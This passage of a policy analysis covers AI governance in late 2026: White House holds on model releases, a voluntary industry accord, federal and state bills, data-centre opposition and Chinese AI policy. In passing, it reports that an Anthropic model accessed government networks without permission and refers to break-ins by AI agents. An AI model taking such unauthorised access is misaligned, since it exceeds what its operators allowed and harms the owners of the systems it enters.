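Hausenloy (2025), an independent policy researcher, divided the people shaping President Trump's AI policy into three factions. One faction, the accelerationists, includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and companies such as Meta and Nvidia. They think heavy regulation crippled nuclear power in the late twentieth century and fear it would do the same to AI. The technology giants reported spending a record $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and had one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. They also supply much of the expertise that officials rely on.

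Security hawks agree that China must not reach superintelligence first, but they disagree about how to prevent it. Some would remove obstacles for American companies, while others would rather hold China back with export controls, secrecy about training methods and government testing of models. Hausenloy thought officials would prefer obstructing China to speeding up America if they feared losing control of AI. The most extreme of them might limit American work on superintelligence in return for a verifiable international agreement.

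The populist right distrusts the whole project. Some are religious traditionalists who object to building "machine gods", and others are workers who lost out from globalisation. They had little influence on formal policy in 2025, but they are an important part of Trump's electorate. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has long attacked large technology companies, was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill he shares with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

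In April 2025 Hausenloy judged the accelerationists to be the strongest faction. He predicted that they would call for only superficial guardrails once the dangers became clear. By late 2026 the administration had put people from different camps on one task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen's investment firm.

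### The government holds back GPT-5.6 and Claude

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described as meant to promote both innovation and security. The order provides for classified tests of AI models, according to a summary in AGORA's archived copy, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The administration also wrote a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept it confidential. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish the framework.

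The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that a similar directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 returned for limited use after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

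David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected publicly. He recalled that Trump had declared a global AI race a year earlier and had promised to win it by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. Two security evaluations gave his side some support by finding that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model protects the public less, since attackers can use a Chinese one. It may still protect the public somewhat if the American model is easier to obtain or better at other dangerous tasks.

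People who were not accelerationists also objected. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the restrictions a way to "crash the U.S. AI market". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky considered them "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value AI companies less if officials could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target".

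How much such a delay costs a company depends on whether its rivals are delayed too. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month for six months, until a rival's better model replaces it. A one-month hold costs the company a sixth of that income if the rival releases its model on schedule. If the government also holds the rival's model for a month, the company loses much less, because its own model stays competitive for longer. Chinese developers would gain a month on both companies, which is what worried Sacks.

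Investors kept backing the industry. Anthropic's record share sale in November came only five months after the government took two of its models off the market. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Pincus's complaint still applies to an informal system, because a company cannot plan for a test it has not seen.

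The June measures delayed products more than research. According to Axios, they restricted who could use the models but not how the companies trained new ones. OpenAI had the much stronger GPT-6 Astra on sale by early September. A longer hold might have reduced the income that pays for training, but this one was too short to show whether it would.

### Bessent's argument that America cannot pause

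Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because the Chinese would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". He assumes that China would keep going whatever the United States did, and that losing the lead would be worse than any danger a pause could avert.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Suppose a pause would raise the chance of China taking the lead by 20 percentage points and lower the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 5 points. The pause is worthwhile only if losing control would be more than four times as bad as losing the lead. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone probably thinks it is, while someone who expects Chinese dominance to end American freedom may disagree. Bessent's claim that "nothing else matters" rules out this comparison.

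The 20 points also depend on the size of the lead and the length of the pause. On 29 September Trump said America was "leading by a lot". A country with a large lead can afford a short delay without falling behind, so if Trump is right, Bessent's argument against a brief slowdown is weaker. But Trump used the lead as a reason not to cooperate with China. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If the government won't slow down when its lead is narrow and won't negotiate when its lead is wide, it won't agree to a joint slowdown at any point in the race.

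Bessent's argument is stronger against a complete and unilateral halt. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, also rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two disagree about whether America can slow down without stopping, which Bessent's remark does not address.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September shows how far the administration would go by consent. Trump signed the two-page document with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

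1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
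4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The accord does not limit how fast a company may train its models or how capable they may become. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and Trump called it only "morally binding". It sets no penalty for breaking a promise. The promises could still gain some legal force indirectly, because regulators and investors can sometimes act against a company that misleads them about what it is doing.

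Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already doing some of this. Anthropic, for example, had promised to let evaluators work inside the company. Meta, xAI and Nvidia had promised less, so the accord probably adds more to their commitments. But each company picks its own auditor, and a board committee's independence depends on that of the people who elect the board, which is a problem at Meta because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

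Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks. Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with freedom to innovate, including in safety. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

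The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In December it agreed dates with the six companies, which are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board review. These promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

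The administration may have gone further on incidents. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that on 9 October the administration required all AI companies to report and fix security incidents, after an Anthropic model accessed government networks without permission. The summary mentions no penalties and is weak evidence for so large a change. Even a binding rule would only help officials learn about failures sooner and would not limit development.

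Hausenloy's prediction of superficial guardrails fits the accord fairly well, but not the June holds, which cost companies sales and angered the accelerationists. Officials with security duties could evidently delay a product when a specific danger worried them, even though the president opposed general limits.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has argued for longer about who may regulate AI than about how fast it should advance. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said developers could not follow 50 sets of rules. Governors and attorneys general of both parties objected, and so did populists who did not trust Washington to replace the state laws it blocked.

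On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. But the vote did show that Republicans, who held the presidency and both chambers, could not agree to override the states.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against what the White House called an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so his administration also asked Congress to act. Its proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National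 Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

How hard it is for a company to comply with many state laws depends on whether they conflict. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. It has a problem if one state forbids what another requires, or if each defines an incident differently. A uniform federal standard would solve that, but a weak one that overrode state laws would also remove stronger rules that states have passed. In a letter of 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked senators to set binding standards, require independent audits and let states go further.

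By then representatives and senators had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Lawmakers from both parties wanted to do something about AI, but they had divided their support among many measures.

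### What the bills and state laws could limit

Three federal bills stood out by December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, none would override stronger state laws, a change they call "a remarkable shift". The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

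| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement or power | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | None directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | None directly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Similar disclosure, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | None directly |
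| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Outside evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Government approval before release | Could delay any advanced release |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government tests before internal or public use; binding standards | Could cap growth in capabilities |

The state laws apply mainly to the largest developers. They make secrecy harder, and SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, but they do not limit how fast a company can train if it publishes its framework and reports its incidents. Disclosure might still slow a company that would be embarrassed by what it had to publish. Illinois was the first state to also require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can find that a company is breaking its own safety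 rules but cannot order it to stop training.

Stronger state measures have failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although his own party controlled the legislature. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill from the same state senator that mostly required disclosure.

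Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a model could be released, so a divided or understaffed regulator would delay releases. It could slow research much less, unless the regulator also restricted the internal use of models awaiting a licence.

The SAFE AI Act, by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would close that gap by putting government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff use them. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of AI development. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make developers specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep to them. It could also limit the inputs to development, such as computing power, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that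 it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a fast but careless company could owe large damages.

Officials could decline to use these powers. An administration that agreed with Bessent might set the limits so high that nobody reached them. Most of the act would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. During those 18 months, models could change more than regulators had planned for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart, differ by 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

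Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress then, which should help bills written by Democrats. Those bills would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. One Republican co-sponsor is a start, but a limit on the speed of AI development will probably need either the president's support or an incident serious enough to split his party.

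### What companies say and what they lobby for

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked the government to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most heavily trained models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had previously supported only disclosure laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, because the dangers had been too unclear for good rules. Anthropic promised substantial money to promote its new proposal.

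On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, whereas Amodei's essay had said that the government should authorise and inspect any private evaluators. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a harder test to meet than the essay's "unacceptable risks". The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

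Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. It also had a legitimate reason to want a court involved. Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism, and by October the Pentagon had spent months punishing his company over a contract. A judge could stop officials from blocking a model out of spite, but requiring officials to prove that a catastrophe is imminent could also stop them from acting in time. A court could guard against abuse with a lower standard of proof. In November Amodei published five principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, which moved his public position still further from the leaked text.

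Alex Bores, a New York legislator, similarly accused OpenAI of fighting audits in several states, including Massachusetts. He described a long history of technology companies "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI replied, according to Axios, that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that OpenAI did not have such a policy yet. The company's reply does not explain why it would resist a law requiring outside evaluators when it already accepts them. It might reasonably prefer one federal audit to several state ones, or it might want to keep the right to choose its evaluators and end their contracts.

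The split in political donations is harder to attribute to disagreements over drafting. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and Brockman, acting as an individual, helped fund Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Bores was an early target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for regulation in similar words, but the donations have gone to opposite sides. The Illinois law will require both companies to undergo yearly audits from 2028 unless Congress overrides it first.

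## Local opposition to data centres

A town council can turn down a data centre by itself, while a limit on frontier AI needs the agreement of Congress and the president. The data centres where developers train and run AI models need land, electricity, permits and often a lot of water for cooling. The largest now draw a gigawatt (GW) or more, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. Residents who oppose a data centre can therefore delay a company's new computing capacity even if they have no opinion about AI safety.

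On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up federal permits for infrastructure. But *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) points out that data centres typically don't need federal permits, so state and local governments still make most of the decisions.

### From proposal to operation

A data centre developer first looks for a large plot near power lines. It often asks local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which anger residents who learn about the plan late. If the zoning allows only farms or houses, the council or county board must vote on whether to change it, usually after a public hearing.

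Relae, a climate services company, counted 16 American projects that local opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven and used zoning bans against four, while developers withdrew the other five. Cancellations usually come before construction starts, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data centre operators. In those cases, the developer loses only some time and planning costs.

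The project also needs a grid connection. The utility works out whether its lines and power stations can handle the load, and state regulators decide how to split the cost of any upgrade between the developer and other customers. In 2024 Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that growth in data centres could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040. Regulators can refuse a power contract or attach expensive conditions to it.

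Many states exempt servers from sales tax, and Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million in the 2023 financial year. A legislature can make every project in its state less profitable by ending such an exemption. Environmental agencies can hold up permits for water use or backup generators, and opponents can sue. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres, because the county had not given the public proper notice.

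Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Residents have much less influence once it starts, and after the site opens they can do little except complain about noise or bills.

### Wake County and Saline

In 2025 a developer was trying to rezone 190 acres in Wake County, North Carolina, for a 250-megawatt data centre. Residents objected to its water use, its effect on air quality and its cost to them. One resident, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media that utility customers would pay for the new infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that the developer withdrew its application in 2026, after protests and changes to the zoning rules.

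A much larger project in Saline Township, Michigan, survived a local vote against it. The developer, Related Digital, wanted to build a 1.4 GW data centre on farmland, and the site later became part of Stargate, for use by OpenAI and Oracle. In September 2025 the township board refused to rezone the land. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks in exchange for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for uses such as fire services and farmland preservation. Fortune (2026) puts the project's cost at $16 billion and reports that construction began weeks after the vote.

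The board's refusal therefore delayed OpenAI very little, and the payments came to less than a thousandth of the project's cost. A small township can seldom afford a long lawsuit against a company about to spend billions. Developers have also sued over local bans in Texas, including Hill County's, and have already had some success, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

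### Local and state moratoriums

A moratorium temporarily halts data centre approvals, giving officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity. Hunter reports that researchers affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November. Local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. The researchers found only 28 for September. The most common length was one year.

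Many of these places had no proposed data centre when they imposed a moratorium. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, although developers had contacted its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific proposal when it imposed a moratorium until 2031 to protect its water supply. Counting moratoriums therefore overstates how many projects they have held up. Moratoriums may still deter developers from applying, but counts of cancelled projects would not include this effect.

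On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. It lasts up to a year and applies to data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the affected projects at $10 billion. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

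Texas matters more to AI developers because they are building so much there, including Stargate's first site, in Abilene. In early August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told regulators and the main grid operator to stop approving connections for data centres until the state had audited them. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large projects faced possible delays, although the order did not cover many others. In *Data center audit lacks specifics*, Cobler (2026) reports that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy watchers doubted that it would curb growth.

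On 21 September, six weeks before the November election, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Texas regulators were reviewing those permits again by 18 November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The timing suggests that Abbott was responding at least partly to voters, and that a governor can give them a visible pause without stopping much construction.

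### How many projects opposition has stopped

Relae and the market research service Heatmap Pro count cancelled projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, also counts delayed ones. The table combines Relae's figures with those in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

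| Period in 2026 | Counter | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| July to September | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |
| January to September | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | – | $260 billion |

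These figures cannot be added together because the same project may appear in several. Heatmap Pro's total for July to September is twice Relae's for the same months, which shows how much the totals depend on method. Heatmap Pro surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local news. It considers its total too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Heatmap Pro and Data Center Watch both sell information about the risk of local opposition, so they have a commercial interest in people taking that risk seriously.

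Heatmap News compares the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend on AI and data centres in 2026. But a project's announced value covers several years of spending, and much of that money might never have been spent even without opposition. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, expected developers to complete only about 10% of the projects then underway, according to Gizmodo. If that rate also applied to the cancelled projects, opposition would have prevented about $26 billion of investment. The figure could be higher, because residents may be more likely to fight projects that look likely to go ahead.

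The effect also looks modest in gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* estimates that local bans have held up 2.3 GW of capacity, equal to about 6% of the 38 GW due to open in 2027. This excludes projects that officials rejected individually. Cancellations removed at least 4.7 GW of planned capacity in 2025, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. S&P Global forecast that American data centres would draw 82.3 GW from utilities in 2026, about 18 GW (28%) more than the year before. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported continued growth despite the cancellations and moratoriums.

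Local opposition could have a larger effect after 2027. Most sites due to open that year won approval before the summer's wave of moratoriums, but a project that loses a zoning vote now might otherwise have opened in 2028 or 2029.

### Whether projects move elsewhere

Nobody publishes a count of cancelled projects that reappear elsewhere, but developers have good reason to try several places at once. Suppose a company wants one data centre and applies in four towns, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is only about 6%. If two refuse and the company builds in one of the others, a tracker may record two cancellations even though the company got all the computing power it wanted.

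Microsoft dropped its plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. In January 2026 the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centres. Companies can also build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing at a large site in Abu Dhabi.

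Blocking a site reduces total data centre capacity most when developers have the equipment but too few places to connect it. If they instead have plenty of sites but too few chips, transformers or gas turbines, they will use the equipment meant for a cancelled project at another site, and total capacity will hardly change.

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data centre projects due to open worldwide that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists local opposition among the causes, along with limited power and shortages of grid equipment. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centres, disputed a similar claim about American capacity but agreed that some projects were late. One was a site for Oracle that had permit problems and had since slipped to 2029. An AI developer counting on that site would have to find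 the capacity elsewhere or do without it for years.

### What people tell pollsters and how they vote

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Most US adults already held this view before the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said the same in February, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it to be faster. Around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

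Poll answers have no direct consequences, however, and "too fast" can refer to jobs or schools as easily as to dangerous models. Votes on data centres can have direct consequences, but they concern a different question. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that favoured development. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for large developments. These places are not a random sample of the country, since measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project.

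*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that the voters' main concerns were electricity costs, land use and local control. Companies can address some of those concerns without slowing down. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres and not to ask for local property tax breaks. If such promises win residents over, the company gets its computing power at a somewhat higher price. People who want slower AI therefore can't rely on these voters to remain allies, even though a blocked data centre helps both groups.

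The votes have made politicians more cautious, at least for now. After the election, some leading House Democrats urged a national moratorium on new data centres, which would do much more than local bans to stop developers from moving projects elsewhere in the country. But in September, Data Center Watch found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

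### The case for building

Virginia's audit commission found that a typical data centre needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 full-time staff once it opens. The tax revenue can last longer than the construction jobs. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them, which keeps residents' property taxes lower. A town that refuses a project may give up that money and still pay higher electricity bills if the project moves to a neighbour on the same grid.

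Supporters also argue that America needs the computing power to stay ahead of China. Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing", which experts consulted by the fact-checkers at PolitiFact considered exaggerated. Even if China did encourage the opposition, residents' complaints about bills or water could still be true. The argument about competition is more serious, because a town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and the demand on its water, while the whole country bears any loss of computing power. At present that loss looks too small to end America's lead, but it would be much larger if Texas and Virginia stopped approving data centres for several years.

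## Divisions within China and talks with the United States

Residents of a Chinese town cannot vote down a data centre or vote out the officials who approved it. The Communist Party controls the only legal trade union federation, and people who criticise national policy in public can lose their jobs or go to prison. Anyone in China who wants to slow AI development therefore mostly has to persuade someone more senior.

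Public pressure has occasionally worked when the demand was local or practical. In 2007 thousands of people marched in Xiamen against a planned chemical plant, and officials moved it to another city. In 2019 programmers used the code-sharing site GitHub to protest against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Several Chinese browsers blocked their page, but two years later the Supreme People's Court declared such schedules illegal. Neither group was opposing a national priority, as a campaign to slow AI would be.

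Leaving is also harder in China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Speaking out is risky even for the wealthy. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks, regulators had stopped his company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares.

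No resignation from a Chinese developer has attracted nearly as much attention as Jacob Coxon's, but this is weak evidence of what Chinese staff think. An outsider might put the chance that a company's researchers are deeply worried at 50%. If worried researchers would speak out within a year 5% of the time, and unworried ones 1% of the time, a year of silence would lower that estimate only to 49%. Foreigners can read China's regulations, official speeches and scientific papers, but they seldom learn what officials argued about beforehand.

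### Planners against local governments

The best-documented disagreement is about wasted money. Local officials advance their careers partly by attracting fashionable industries, so many subsidised AI data centres at the same time. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The next month the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning body, warned against disorderly competition in AI.

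They had reason to complain. That July, Reuters reported that many of the new centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, and that more than 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months. But cancelling such projects could speed up AI development. If ten centres with 1,000 chips each run at 25% of capacity, they do the work of 2,500 fully used chips. If planners block five of them and the other five run at 60%, the total rises to 3,000.

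In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. The plan emphasizes using AI throughout the economy more than reaching superintelligence first. Some companies are more ambitious. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was working towards artificial superintelligence.

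### Rules that delay products

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, can hold back a chatbot more directly than any American agency. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under guidance from 2024, they are supposed to test a model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also refuse to answer at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Many of the forbidden answers are political, though the tests also cover discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets.

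Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, more than five months later, while ChatGPT was spreading abroad. China's approval rules probably delayed Baidu's research much less, because they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services, so approval had become fairly routine.

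The rules also changed under domestic pressure. A draft from April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. Chinese scholars and companies objected, and under the final version, companies only had to take effective steps to improve the data. Six other government bodies, including the planning commission and the science ministry, joined the regulator in issuing the final rules. Experts and industry influenced policy in this case, but they were pushing for fewer restrictions.

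A different policy, favouring Chinese chips, may have slowed a frontier model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, and DeepSeek had to postpone the model. The government evidently accepted some delay to depend less on American suppliers. It still seemed to be doing so in November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his estimate that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. Bessent had an interest in describing American controls as a success, but few would dispute that Nvidia's chips are better.

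### Safety promises and senior scientists

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and protect them from theft, but did not promise to stop training at any particular level of danger. Zhipu AI had gone further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it joined Western developers in agreeing not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below a set threshold. The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their thresholds by February 2025, and Zhipu missed the deadline.

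The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published a more specific framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and calls for suspending the deployment or development of those in the red zone. The framework is voluntary, and there is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has halted frontier training because of it.

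Some of China's most respected scientists have asked for firmer limits. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, met Western colleagues in Beijing in March 2024. He and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement there that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Both men also signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Xi wrote Yao a friendly public letter in 2024, so Yao's prestige probably gives him protection that a junior engineer could not count on.

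Other scientists with official positions want China to go faster. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, has compared the technology's importance to that of China's early nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. Both groups advise the government, so outsiders cannot tell from their access alone which has more influence.

Warnings about AI also come from inside Chinese companies. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should warn the public. He was representing DeepSeek, which continued to train models.

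### The "Cold War playbook"

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and tighter limits on chip sales to China. The next day, an editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the *Global Times* said his real aim was to hold back China's AI, preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of decisions about global rules. It added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is one of Amodei's own main fears.

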